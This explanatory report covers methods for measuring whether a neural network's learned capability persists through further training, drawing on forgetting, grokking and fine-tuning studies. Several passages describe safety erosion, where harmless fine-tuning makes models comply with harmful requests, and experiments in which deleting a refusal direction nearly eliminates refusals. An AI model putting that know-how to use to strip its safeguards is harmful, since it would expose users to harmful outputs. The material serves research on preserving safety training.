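# How to measure whether a trained capability survives further training

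## What it means for a capability to persist

Neural networks usually learn in stages. A developer trains a language model on a large body of text and then trains it to follow instructions. Later, a customer may train it on legal contracts or the company's own code. Each stage can add new abilities and damage earlier ones. Research on persistence tries to determine what happens to one such ability, such as adding two numbers or choosing the right pronoun, during later training.

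A *capability* is something a model can do reliably on a stated class of inputs. *Later training* is any training after the model acquires the capability, on the same or different data. The *handoff* is the moment when the training that taught the capability ends and later training begins. A *checkpoint* is a copy, saved during training, of the model's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. *Retention* is how much of the capability measured at the handoff remains at a later checkpoint. Retention is difficult to determine mainly because the capability is difficult to measure.

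### Why training on one thing damages another

Networks learn by gradient descent. For each batch of examples, a program computes a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's outputs are. It then computes the gradient, which gives, for each weight, how quickly the loss would grow if that weight increased slightly. Finally, it moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

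The trouble is that many abilities depend on the same weights. Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989), in *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?*, give the example of a model that learns to pronounce written words. It learns GAVE, then trains on HAVE, and the weight changes that fix HAVE can spoil GAVE. Call the old capability A, the new material B, their losses $L_A$ and $L_B$, and the step size $\eta$. One training step on B changes the loss on A by approximately

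$$\Delta L_A \approx -\eta \, \nabla L_A \cdot \nabla L_B$$

When the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, training on B also improves A, which researchers call backward transfer. When they point in opposing directions, A gets worse. Ordinary training on B does nothing to prevent this decline, because the loss on B contains no term for A.

How badly A suffers depends on what the new examples have in common, with A and with each other. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, worked this out for factual recall in a small two-layer network. Every fact has a key (the subject of the question) and a value (the answer), and all keys share a common component of strength $\alpha$. When the network trains on new facts B, its internal representation $h_a$ of an old fact moves, to leading order, at the rate

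$$\dot{h}_a = -\alpha \, \bar{\delta}_B$$

where $\bar{\delta}_B$ is the average error signal from the new facts. The right-hand side contains nothing specific to the old fact, so all the old facts shift together. A transformer that trained on invented biographies behaved in much the same way. When the new answers all came from one half of the possible answers, recall of old facts from the other half collapsed well before the network had learned the new ones, though it partly recovered later. New answers from both halves produced a slow, steady decline instead.

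### Catastrophic forgetting

The effect got its name in 1989, when Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on the seventeen single-digit addition problems that involve a one, and then on the seventeen that involve a two. According to the review *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999), the network's accuracy on the ones fell from 100% to 20% within the first five learning trials on the twos, to 1% after five more, and to zero by the fifteenth. People who learn a second list of word pairs also forget some of the first, but gradually, which is why the network's forgetting was called "catastrophic". Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same rapid loss of well-learned material. French traced the problem to the single set of shared weights that also gives these networks their ability to generalise.

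Hetherington and Seidenberg rebuilt the addition experiment with sixteen problems in each set and confirmed the collapse. The average number of correct answers on the ones dropped from 16 to 8.6 after one pass through the twos, and to 2.8 after five. But they disputed what the collapse meant. They blamed the rigid schedule of one block of problems after another, and they noticed that the network relearned the ones faster than it learned a fresh set.

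Two research communities study this event under different names. Researchers in continual learning, who study models that learn tasks in sequence, still call it catastrophic forgetting. AI-safety researchers use the term safety erosion when a model trained to refuse harmful requests begins to comply after someone fine-tunes it (trains it further, usually on a smaller and narrower dataset). Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, connect the two by treating safety training as the old task and the customer's data as the new one. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, trained two open models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, on code, German-language summaries and science questions, in all six orders. Averaged over those orders, plain fine-tuning made both models more likely to comply with harmful requests, although none of the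 three tasks involved harm.

Alssum and colleagues point out that forgetting only partly explains the loss of refusals when the customer's data contain harmful examples, because the later training also teaches the opposite of what the model had learned. With harmless data, losing refusals seems comparable to losing a skill such as addition, so researchers can test whether refusals survive with methods used to test whether addition does. Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Forgetting Is Everywhere*, complain that the fields studying forgetting have worked in relative isolation, each with its own terms and evaluation methods, and that decades of study have produced no unified definition of it.

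### Behaviour and mechanism

Suppose a network adds two-digit numbers without error. It may have learned to add the units, carry if necessary, and then add the tens, or it may have memorised the sums of all 10,000 pairs from 00 + 00 to 99 + 99. Both methods give the same answer for every pair, so the model's behaviour, meaning what it outputs for a given input, is the same even though the *mechanism*, the internal computation that produces the answers, is different.

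*In-domain accuracy* is the share of right answers on test items from the same distribution as the capability's training data. Here it is 100% whether the network adds or looks up answers in a table. The difference appears on longer numbers. If the network splits them into two-digit blocks and looks up each block, it answers 2567 + 1358 with 3825 instead of 3925, because the table can't carry from one block to the next. *Learning to Execute* (2014), an early study of networks that predict the output of short programs, acknowledges that its own model may have memorised answers. The extent is unknown because the training and test items came from the same distribution.

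Real networks can learn different methods for the same task. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied networks trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. They found that small changes to the training settings or starting weights could lead networks to learn qualitatively different algorithms from the same data, and that some networks ran several algorithms in parallel. A single network can also change its method during training, as in grokking, when it switches late from memorised answers to a general rule.

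After later training, whether a model's answers are right can therefore vary independently of whether the original mechanism is still there. That gives four cases, illustrated here with a network that had learned to carry.

| Answers | Original mechanism | What has happened to the adding network | In-domain accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Still at work | It carries as before | High |
| Right | Replaced | It now looks the sums up in a memorised table | High |
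| Wrong | Still present | It still works out the carry, but the result no longer reaches the output | Low |
| Wrong | Gone | Nothing in it computes a carry any more | Low |

An accuracy score distinguishes the upper half of the table from the lower half, but not the rows within each half. A larger test of the same kind only makes the score more precise.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado probably saw Llama keep giving the right answers through a changed mechanism. Arditi and colleagues had earlier traced refusal in 13 open models to a single direction in each model's internal activations. Deleting that direction nearly eliminated refusal of harmful prompts. But after fine-tuning that mixed in examples of refusals, Llama still mostly refused, even when the researchers deleted the refusal direction they had extracted from the fine-tuned checkpoint. The training may have built a second route to refusal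 or spread the old one over several directions. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it deleted only one direction, taken from one layer.

*Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) provides evidence that behaviour can go wrong while its cause is still in place. The experimenters steered a model by editing its weights to change the strength of one chosen direction, then fine-tuned it. In some conditions the behaviour reverted substantially, even though fine-tuning had undone only 0.4% of the edit on average and never more than 2%. Fine-tuning disturbed the edited direction more than random ones, but almost at right angles to the change that would have reversed the edit. The result shows that this case can occur, but it is weak evidence of how common the case is, because a deliberate edit is simpler than a learned skill.

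Better test items help with some of these ambiguities. The table and the carrying procedure give different answers on four-digit sums, so testing those sums will reveal the difference. Other mechanisms give the same answers on every test item. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) constructs two small networks, one with feedback loops and one without, whose outputs have exactly the same probability distribution at a chosen delay after the input. Setting the input and reading the output at that delay can't distinguish them, however many trials are run, but recording a single internal unit distinguishes them at odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

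### Three questions in one

"Does the capability persist?" runs together three questions that different people have reason to ask.

A company about to release a fine-tuned model wants to know whether the model will still show the capability when people use it. This is a question about behaviour, so the company can answer it by testing the model on items that resemble users' requests. In-domain accuracy is a good measure only to the extent that those requests resemble the original training data.

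Whether the same computation still produces the answers matters to someone who relies on their earlier study of the mechanism, for instance to predict how the model will behave on unfamiliar inputs. Finding out requires measurements inside the model, and the answer depends on how finely one describes a computation. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the different circuits earlier studies found for modular addition implement one abstract algorithm. (A *circuit* is a subset of a network's components that carries out a particular computation.) If so, two of Zhong and colleagues' networks could share an algorithm even though their circuits differ. According to *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026), a model can also keep a well-established mechanism during further training but move it to other components, so a tester who checks only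 the original components would wrongly report it missing.

A capability that seems lost may also come back with little retraining. This matters most to someone who wanted it gone, such as a developer who has trained a model not to give dangerous instructions and worries that a few more examples would restore that ability. The test is to retrain the model and measure how much training it needs to recover the capability. Researchers adopted this test early. The first studies of catastrophic forgetting counted an item as forgotten if the network's outputs strayed too far from the right pattern, but by the time of a workshop that French summarised in *Catastrophic interference in connectionist networks*, all the speakers measured "actual forgetting" by how long the network took to relearn the old material.

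The answers to these questions give the usual words for loss a definite meaning:

- A *suppressed* capability is absent from behaviour, but the model recovers it with far less training than learning it anew would take.
- An *erased* capability is gone from behaviour, and relearning it is no cheaper than for a comparable model that never had it.
- A *displaced* capability is one where the model can still do the task in some fashion, but another rule or a shortcut has outcompeted the rule it learned.

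Displacement is the difficult case for accuracy scores. For example, the adding network might drift into adding each column separately if its later training contains only sums without a carry. It would still answer 23 + 45 correctly but get 27 + 45 wrong, so its score would depend on how many of the test sums need a carry.

Palit and colleagues point out that accuracy at a single point in training, even when low, cannot show whether knowledge has been erased or only suppressed. Sanati and colleagues observe that a learner can also lose relevant knowledge without any immediate change in performance. They warn against treating every parameter change as forgetting, since some updates add information without destroying any.

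There is no agreed unit for measuring the mechanism. This report uses *integrity metric* for any measure of whether the original mechanism is still present and still produces the answers. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado measure the angle between the old and new refusal directions and, separately, how much refusal drops when they delete the new one. The steering experiment measures the fraction of a weight edit that training has reversed. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports how much of the base model's circuit remains. It finds that at peak performance on the new task, reinforcement learning (training by reward) keeps 15.8 percentage points more of the circuit than supervised fine-tuning (training on model answers). *Navigating by Old Maps* uses one score for whether a mechanism has moved and another for how settled it is.

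These numbers do not convert into one another, and a model can score well on one of them and still behave badly. In Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's Mistral runs, the method that kept the refusal direction closer to the original cut successful attacks by an average of 5.4 percentage points from the base model's level. Training on example refusals rotated the direction further and cut successful attacks by 51.1 points, though the model also began to refuse many harmless requests. A report that a model's "integrity" is 80% is uninformative unless it states what was measured and in which part of the network.

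## Choosing the later training and the comparison models

A report that a capability persists is uninformative unless it states what training the capability persisted through. A tester therefore has to specify the later training first: its data, its learning rate (the step size $\eta$ in gradient descent), the number of updates, the optimizer state, and whether any of the old data reappears. The tester must also choose which other models go through the same training, because a drop in accuracy has several possible causes.

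A high score at the handoff is not a reliable sign of durability, so the model also has to be tested after further training, even though this takes more work. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that two training recipes that look equivalent at the handoff can diverge substantially after further fine-tuning. How long a capability lasts depends partly on when its data first appear in training and on what else the model is learning at the time.

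### Three models with the same score

Some popular recipes teach a language model to reason by showing it a thousand worked solutions or fewer, many times over. Sheikh (2026), in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*, investigated whether this repetition has a cost that appears only later. Sheikh sampled solutions to competition mathematics problems from Qwen3.5-9B-Base, an open language model, and kept the correct ones. Three copies of the model then trained on these solutions for 140 updates, with 32 solutions per update:

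- The *drilled* model saw 579 solutions about 7.7 times each.
- The *once-trained* model saw 4,480 solutions, each to a different problem, once.
- The *fresh-solution* model saw the drilled model's 579 problems just as often, but with a new correct solution at almost every visit.

The drilled model was trained on fewer problems than the once-trained model, and on the same texts repeatedly. The fresh-solution model separates the effects of these two differences. If its capability survives later training and the drilled model's doesn't, the damage comes from repeating the texts, not from the small number of problems.

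At the handoff, the drilled model solved 95.4% of attempts on 221 held-out problems, and the other two solved 94.6%. Sheikh then trained all three for one pass over 8,544 examples from No Robots, a dataset of instructions and replies. The drilled model fell to 86.0%, while the once-trained model scored 94.8% and the fresh-solution model 95.0%. Sheikh summarises such results as an extra loss, which is the drilled model's loss minus the once-trained model's:

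$$(95.4 - 86.0) - (94.6 - 94.8) = 9.6 \text{ points}$$

The 95% interval is 6.9 to 12.4 points. The drilled model also lost more than the once-trained one when the solutions came from a stronger model, when the base was a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model or Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, and when the task was arithmetic. Handoff accuracy did not indicate the later loss in any of the mathematics runs.

Sheikh looked for a better warning sign. The candidate, $B$, uses reasoning texts written by the base model and measures how much less probable they have become under the trained model, averaged over the $n$ scored tokens (words or pieces of words):

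$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\frac{q_i}{r_i}$$

Here $q_i$ is the base model's probability for token $i$ given the preceding text, and $r_i$ is the trained model's. $B$ was 0.111 for the drilled model and 0.0004 for each of the others, so it distinguished the fragile model before any later training. Most of the change came from places where the drilled model favoured the same token as the base model, but more strongly. To test whether this sharpening caused the fragility, Sheikh produced it without repetition, by training a model once on solutions sampled with less randomness. Its $B$ rose to 0.082, but its extra loss stayed within two points of zero in two harsh tests. Conversely, an exploratory arithmetic model with a $B$ of only 0.0085 lost 27.1 points. A high $B$ is a reason to run the later training, but measuring $B$ can't replace that training.

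### The same model under different later training

How much the drilled model lost depended heavily on what Sheikh did to it next.

| Later training | Updates | Learning rate | Drilled model afterwards | Extra loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, one full pass | 267 | $1 \times 10^{-4}$ | 86.0% | 9.6 |
| Instructions | 60 | $1 \times 10^{-4}$ | 82.2% | 13.1 |
| Instructions with some old data | 60 | $1 \times 10^{-4}$ | 94.3% | 1.1 |
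| Mixed chat data | 60 | $1 \times 10^{-4}$ | 85.4% | 10.3 |
| Instructions, stress test | 20 | $3 \times 10^{-4}$ | 59.3% | 36.2 |
| Instructions, longer stress test | 60 | $3 \times 10^{-4}$ | 41.6% | 55.2 |
| Answers without reasoning, stress test | 20 | $3 \times 10^{-4}$ | 22.5% | 73.1 |

The learning rate had a large effect. Twenty updates at the higher rate and sixty at the lower rate give the same total step (rate multiplied by updates), but the extra loss was 36.2 points at the higher rate and 13.1 at the lower. The full pass had more than four times that total step and did less damage than either.

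The data mattered too. With Qwen, at the same rate and number of updates, training on answers without reasoning lowered the score about twice as much as training on instructions. But answer-only training isn't always more damaging. Nemotron's drilled model showed the reverse, scoring 22.3% after the instruction stress test and 54.2% after the answer-only one. Even between two drilled Qwen models, trained on different sets of 579 solutions, the choice of stage determined which one appeared more durable. The second set's model scored 81.4% against the first's 59.3% after instruction training, but 5.5% against 22.5% after answer-only training.

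*Replay* means mixing earlier training data into the later training. Sheikh replaced 2 of the 32 examples in each batch with texts from the model's earlier training, the same repeated texts that had made it fragile. The drilled model's extra loss fell from 13.1 points to 1.1, with an interval that includes zero. Sheikh tried replay only at the lower learning rate, so we don't know whether this little replay would also protect the model in the stress tests.

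It is easy to leave out of a report whether the optimizer was reset before later training and which weights that training could change. Many optimizers, including the Adam optimizer that Sheikh used, keep running averages of recent gradients. If later training starts with those averages, the old task still has some influence on the first updates. Sheikh reset them before the full pass. Sheikh also used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the base model and trains a small set of added weights called an adapter. The losses in the table occurred when later training continued on the same adapter. When Sheikh merged the adapter into the base weights and trained a new one, the drilled model kept the capability through the full pass.

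The right later training depends on what the measurement is for. A company that expects customers to fine-tune its model on instruction data, at a modest learning rate and without access to the old data, should test it under those conditions. A developer who wants to know what it would take to break the capability needs to test several harsh training stages with different data.

### Free and forced accuracy

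All the accuracies so far are *forced*, meaning that the tester starts the reply with the marker that opens a reasoning block and the model continues from there. *Free* accuracy is measured without supplying the marker. Comparing the two separates the model's ability to reason from its tendency to start reasoning on its own.

Before any training, the Qwen base model scored 94.7% when a reasoning block was opened for it (forced) but only 74.7% when it was not (free). All three reasoning-trained models scored about 95% on both. The reasoning training had therefore mostly taught the model to reason unprompted, and had added almost nothing to what it could solve once it was reasoning. After twenty updates of the instruction stress test, none of the models opened a reasoning block on its own, and free accuracy fell to between 22.4% and 33.5%. With the block opened for them, the base and once-trained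 models were as accurate as before, and only the model trained for 7.7 passes had lost much accuracy.

A tester who measured only free accuracy would have concluded that all the models had lost the skill, and one who measured only forced accuracy would have missed a change that every user would notice. The company in the first of the three questions about persistence needs to measure free accuracy, since its customers won't open reasoning blocks by hand.

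Forcing does not recover everything a model can still do. After the answer-only stress test, 49% of the drilled model's forced replies stopped within 100 tokens. Sheikh tried continuing short or unfinished replies with the word "Wait", but the competence looked lost at that point because accuracy rose only from 22.5% to 26.1% after the answer-only test and from 59.3% to 71.7% after the instruction stress test.

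Retraining, however, showed that the drilled model's mathematics was suppressed rather than erased. Sheikh trained the broken models on correct solutions to new problems and tested them along the way. After the instruction stress test, one update raised the drilled model from 59.3% to 84.7%, and five updates, or 160 examples, raised it to 93.9%. After answer-only training, five updates raised it from 22.5% to 92.8%. The same retraining changed a once-trained model's score by at most 0.6 points, so the new examples did not simply improve every model. Twenty updates of reasoning about mostly non-mathematical chat prompts worked nearly as well, restoring the two broken models to 94.0% and 92.3%, so much of what the drilled model had lost seems to have been the habit of sustaining a line of reasoning.

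### How far these results reach

A harsher stage of later training produces a bigger effect, but not necessarily a more repeatable one. In the instruction stress test, the extra loss across four drilled sets was 12.6, 36.2, 48.9 and 61.1 points. The interval for the 36.2-point result ran only from 31.9 to 40.4 because it covered uncertainty from the choice of test problems, not from the choice of training solutions. At the lower learning rate, the three runs agreed better, with extra losses between 13.1 and 17.8 points.

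Of the 70 predictions Sheikh registered before collecting the data, 50 held, 17 failed wholly or partly, and 3 could not be evaluated. Most of the failures were on the arithmetic task, where Sheikh had predicted that forced accuracy would hold through 80 updates of answer-only training. The accuracy of a model trained by reinforcement learning dropped only from 62.2% to 59.4% after 20 updates, but by update 80 it had fallen to 21.4% in one run and 53.9% in a rerun. A test that stopped at 20 updates would have missed the decline, and a single run to 80 would have given a misleading estimate of it.

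Sheikh also wrongly predicted that later training would move the drilled model further from the base model's reasoning than it moved the others. Instead, the drilled model moved slightly back towards the base while its accuracy collapsed. It is still unexplained why repeated texts make the skill fragile.

Sheikh used LoRA for all the training and did not test whether the same thing happens when every weight can change. Larger adapters did not protect the drilled model. The base model could already solve nearly all the test problems, so the mathematics experiments measured damage to an existing ability rather than the survival of a new one. Sheikh tested a new skill only once, with multiplication in base 7, and there repetition mainly made the skill harder to learn.

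### When more pretraining makes a model fragile

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found that pretraining, the long first stage of a language model's training, can also make a model look better at the handoff and do worse afterwards. They fine-tuned saved checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, on a dialogue dataset called Anthropic-HH. The checkpoint that had seen 3 trillion tokens was better before fine-tuning than the one that had seen 2.3 trillion. After fine-tuning it was up to 3% worse at following instructions and about 2% worse on several standard benchmarks. They call this catastrophic overtraining. If $\theta_1$ is the earlier checkpoint, $\theta_2$ the later one, $\text{FT}$ the fine-tuning and $L$ the loss on general tasks, then

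$$L(\theta_1) > L(\theta_2) \quad \text{but} \quad L(\text{FT}(\theta_1)) < L(\text{FT}(\theta_2))$$

Springer and colleagues acknowledge a confound in the public OLMo checkpoints. These come from a single training run whose learning rate fell over time, so the later checkpoint had seen more data and also trained at a lower rate. To remove this difference, the team pretrained small models of 15 to 90 million weights on between 4 and 128 billion tokens and lowered the rate to zero in every run. They then added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise damaged its predictions of ordinary text. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate also did more damage to longer-trained models. As pretraining gets longer, the model at first still performs better after these changes, because the gain from pretraining exceeds the extra damage, but eventually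 the damage grows faster than the gain.

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, accept the effect but attribute it instead to the falling learning rate in pretraining, which leaves the model in a sharper region of the loss, where a small change in the weights can raise the loss steeply. This explanation fits the public checkpoints well. It less obviously accounts for the small models, which all ended at a learning rate of zero, although the longer runs spent more updates at low rates.

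Rofin and colleagues also improved on the usual comparison of learning rates. A model fine-tuned at a low rate may forget less merely because it has learned less of the new task. They therefore compared four one-billion-parameter models at equal training loss on the new task, and the higher rates still did more damage to general abilities. Their explanation starts from a single update of size $\alpha$. The drift in the model's internal representations grows roughly in proportion to $\alpha$, but the loss $\ell$ on the new task falls by less and less for each increase in step size. So the drift paid for each unit of progress,

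$$\frac{\alpha}{\ell(0) - \ell(\alpha)}$$

rises with $\alpha$. Large steps reach the same point on the new task after more drift.

Other work suggests that overtraining is not inevitable. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) compares an abrupt switch to instruction data with a gradual one and with constant replay of pretraining data. With the learning rate tuned for the new task, both alternatives reduced the damage from long pretraining. With gradual switching, the last checkpoint, supposedly the most overtrained, gave the best result on one instruction dataset. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) partly supports Springer and colleagues, finding that longer pretraining can make language models less stable under small changes to their weights during fine-tuning. However, it measures how stable training is, not whether a particular skill survives.

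These studies also show that the rule for choosing the learning rate is part of the later training. Springer and colleagues picked the rate that worked best on the new task, as a customer with no interest in the old abilities probably would. They note that if a longer-trained model does best at a much lower rate, the degradation may not appear. A careful developer might instead choose settings that also protect old abilities. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) tested how many abilities such a developer has to check by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on science questions and tracking nine prior abilities, most of which rose and fell together. Of the 84 possible sets of three abilities, 23 led to the same choice of checkpoint as all nine under both fine-tuning methods tested. A tester should say whether the experiment represents the customer or the careful developer, because the same model may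 pass for one and fail for the other.

### What each comparison model rules out

A trained model may score lower after later training simply because that training harms any model, whatever it learned before. To check, the tester puts the base model, which skipped the earlier training, through the same later stage. Under the instruction stress test, Nemotron's base model fell from 93.6% to 83.6%, so the later training alone, without any effect of repetition, could explain about 10 of the 71 points that the drilled Nemotron lost.

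Comparing the trained model only with the base model is not enough. Sheikh's untrained 35-billion-parameter model fell from 96.0% to 48.1% in the same test, slightly below the drilled model's 50.8%, so a tester with only these two models would have concluded that drilling did no harm. The once-trained model still scored 91.0%, which shows that reasoning training could have protected the ability and that this protection was lost through drilling. The base model also started later training with a new adapter, while the trained models continued with their own, which may explain some of its drop.

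Comparing the model with one trained by another method but matched at the handoff rules out the possibility that the two were unequal from the start. The models in the base-7 experiment were not matched. The task was to multiply two five-digit numbers within 2,048 tokens, which the base model managed 0.2% of the time. After 60 updates on instructions, the drilled model fell from 37.9% to 26.6% and the once-trained model from 66.3% to 50.8%. The gap between the final scores met the criterion for fragility that Sheikh had set in advance. But because the starting scores were so different, which model lost more depends on how the loss is measured. The once-trained model lost more points, while the drilled model lost a slightly larger share of its initial accuracy.

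Whether two models match can also depend on test settings such as the limit on reply length. In one arithmetic comparison, a model trailed another by 10.7 points when replies could run to 4,096 tokens and by 6.3 points when they could run to 16,384. Sheikh had required the scores to be within 5 points of each other at the shorter limit, so Sheikh treated the comparison as uninterpretable.

The later training might also teach some of the capability itself. Sheikh's mixed chat data came from sources that were not about mathematics, but a search for mathematical patterns still matched 10.4% of it, mostly code tasks and grade-school word problems. The control for this is a matched model that never had the experience. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) recommends it for AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks and can store what they learn outside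 its weights. The tester compares an agent that keeps its accumulated experience with one whose experience has been wiped, under otherwise identical conditions:

$$\Delta P_t = P_{\text{stateful}}(t) - P_{\text{reset}}(t)$$

For a capability stored in the weights, the closest equivalent is a twin model that trains for the same number of updates on unrelated data and then goes through the same later training. The twin controls for the general benefit of extra training, which the untrained base does not. If the twin ends up as good as the model that learned the capability, the final score is no evidence that anything persisted.

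This control also shows when there was little to retain. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* recommends calculating a retained share only if the experience produced a gain. In Sheikh's mathematics runs, the drilled model's forced accuracy at the handoff was only 0.7 points above the base model's, so a retained share of that gain would be almost meaningless. The gain in free accuracy was about 20 points, which is large enough to track.

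Finally, the tester needs a run with no later training. This involves scoring the unchanged handoff checkpoint again whenever they score a later checkpoint, with the same software and settings. The handoff checkpoint's weights stay the same, so any change in its score comes from the measurement. For example, when Sheikh loaded the 35-billion-parameter base model twice and scored the same texts, the log-probabilities differed by 0.0030 per token on average, because the model's computation is not exactly repeatable.

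### Elapsed training and interfering training

It is natural to plot retention against the number of later updates, as if each update were a day on which the model might forget. But *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* warns that delay and intervening experience are not interchangeable. It proposes measuring an agent's gain immediately after learning, $\Delta^0$, and again after a delay $d$ and an amount of interference $m$, and reporting

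$$\frac{\Delta(d, m)}{\Delta^0}$$

over a grid of both. Interference here includes the number of new experiences, how closely they resemble the old ones and whether they conflict with them.

For a capability in the weights, calendar time does nothing, and the counterpart of delay is the number of updates. The earlier approximation for the damage from one step makes the distinction clear. Summed over $T$ steps on new material B, the change in the loss on the old capability A is roughly

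$$\Delta L_A \approx -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \eta_t \, \nabla L_A(\theta_t) \cdot \nabla L_B(\theta_t)$$

where $\theta_t$ is the model's weights at step $t$. Elapsed training is $T$, and interference depends on how strongly the gradients oppose each other. A thousand steps whose gradients are nearly unrelated to A's may do little harm, while twenty strongly opposing ones can ruin it.

In Sheikh's results, both the type of data and the amount of later training affected how much the drilled model lost. At the lower learning rate, it scored 82.8% after 20 updates on instructions and 82.2% after 60, so tripling the training lowered the score by only 0.6 points. At the higher rate, with 20 updates, switching the data from instructions to bare answers roughly doubled the extra loss. More training also lowered the score at that rate, from 59.3% after 20 instruction updates to 41.1% after 40, after which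 it levelled off.

A simple experiment separates the effect of interfering data from the effect of additional updates. One copy of the model trains for 100 updates on the interfering data. A second gets the same updates in the same order, interleaved with 100 updates on filler data. A third trains only on the filler, to check that it is harmless. If the first two copies end with the same accuracy, interference accounts for the loss. If the second does worse and the filler alone does no damage, the additional updates must be making the interference more harmful. The filler must not contain examples of the old capability, since even a small amount of replay can prevent the loss. The learning rate should also stay constant, as it did after a short warm-up in Rofin and colleagues' experiments, because a schedule that decays over the whole run would give the same interfering batch a different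 step size in each copy.

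## Choosing test items that show whether the rule is still used

A model can stop using a rule and still get most test items right, because a simpler method, or *shortcut*, often gives the same answer. For example, an adding network that has stopped carrying can still get 23 + 45 right. This is an *agree item*, because the rule and the shortcut give the same answer. The sum 27 + 45 is a *conflict item*, because the answer is 72 with carrying and 62 without it. Conflict items show which method the model uses, and agree items serve as a control.

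### Why accuracy can stay high

Suppose that a share $c$ of the test items are conflict items, and that the model follows the rule on a share $r$ of them and the shortcut on the rest. It gets every agree item right, which contributes $1 - c$ to its accuracy. The conflict items contribute $cr$. So

$$\text{accuracy} = (1 - c) + cr = 1 - c(1 - r)$$

If 3% of the test items are conflict items ($c = 0.03$) and the model never follows the rule ($r = 0$), overall accuracy is still 97%, although accuracy on the conflict items is zero. If the model follows the rule on half of the conflict items, overall accuracy is 98.5%, which is three mistakes on a 200-item test.

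When a tester draws pairs of two-digit numbers uniformly at random, 45% of the sums need a carry from the units to the tens. A network that drops this carry would score 55% on these sums, but 97% on a set where only 3% need a carry.

The formula assumes that the model makes no other mistakes. If it also gets a share $e$ of the agree items wrong, then

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - c(1 - r) - (1 - c)e$$

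If conflict items make up 3% of the test, a model that scores 97% may have lost the rule completely and failed all of them, or it may still use the rule and make scattered errors on 3% of all items. Scoring the conflict and agree items separately distinguishes these cases.

Researchers met this problem in natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence implies another. One shortcut is to answer yes whenever all the words of the second sentence appear in the first. It fails on "The doctor was paid by the actor", which contains every word of "The doctor paid the actor" but doesn't imply it. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019) introduced HANS, a test set built to expose this shortcut and two related ones. According to *SesameBERT* (2019), the language model BERT did well on MNLI, a standard inference dataset, but poorly on HANS. MNLI probably contains too few examples that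 contradict the word-overlap shortcut to stop a model from learning it or to expose it in the ordinary MNLI test. A larger model didn't obviously help in a comparison cited by *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (2023), where RoBERTa and the much larger GPT-3, both fine-tuned on MNLI, performed similarly on HANS.

### Memorised answers: grokking and ungrokking

In small arithmetic tasks, the alternative to using the rule is often recalling memorised answers. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on half of the equations for division modulo 97 and tested it on the other half. Its accuracy on the training equations was close to perfect within 1,000 steps. It showed very little sign of generalising to the held-out equations until 100,000 steps, and its accuracy on them became nearly perfect only after close to a million. They called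 this late generalisation *grokking*.

The training equations are like agree items because a network can answer them from memory or by using the rule, while the held-out equations are like conflict items because it can't get the right answers from memory. Networks took longer to generalise when they had fewer training equations. In a task that combined permutations, Power and colleagues found that when 25–30% of the table was available for training, removing another 1% of the data raised the median time to generalise by 40–50%.

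Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, proposed an explanation based on weight decay, a penalty on large weights that many developers add to the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{fit}} + \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here $L_{\text{fit}}$ measures how badly the network fits the training data, $\theta$ is its weights, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. A memorising circuit and a generalising circuit can fit the training data equally well, so the penalty favours whichever needs smaller weights to give equally confident answers. The generalising circuit needs the same weights however many equations the dataset contains, because the rule already covers new ones. The memorising circuit has to store each new equation, so the weights it needs grow with the dataset. Let $P_{\text{gen}}$ be the size of the weights that the generalising circuit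 needs, and $P_{\text{mem}}(D)$ the size that the memorising circuit needs for $D$ equations. The *critical dataset size* $D_{\text{crit}}$ is where they are equal:

$$P_{\text{mem}}(D_{\text{crit}}) = P_{\text{gen}}$$

The rule is more efficient than memorisation only above this size. Grokking takes a long time because the network learns the rule more slowly than it memorises, even when the rule is more efficient.

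Varma and colleagues predicted that this would also work in reverse. If a network that has grokked trains further on fewer than $D_{\text{crit}}$ equations, the memorising circuit needs smaller weights than the generalising one, so weight decay gradually shifts strength to the memorising circuit. Training accuracy stays at 100% because either circuit gives correct answers to the remaining training equations. But accuracy falls on the equations left out of the smaller set, since only the generalising circuit can solve them. They called this *ungrokking*.

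"Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency" took networks that had learned addition modulo 113 from the full dataset of 12,769 equations and trained them further on subsets of 390 to 1,494, to test its prediction that they would lose the rule if the subset was too small. Accuracy on held-out equations ended up poor with the smallest subsets and middling with intermediate ones. It hardly depended on the strength of the weight decay, as the theory predicts, because the strength doesn't change whether the circuit for the rule or the one for memorizing needs smaller weights to produce the same outputs. The paper also estimated the strength of each circuit by splitting the output scores into a part that matches the rule's known formula and a remainder, but held-out accuracy alone was enough to reveal the loss.

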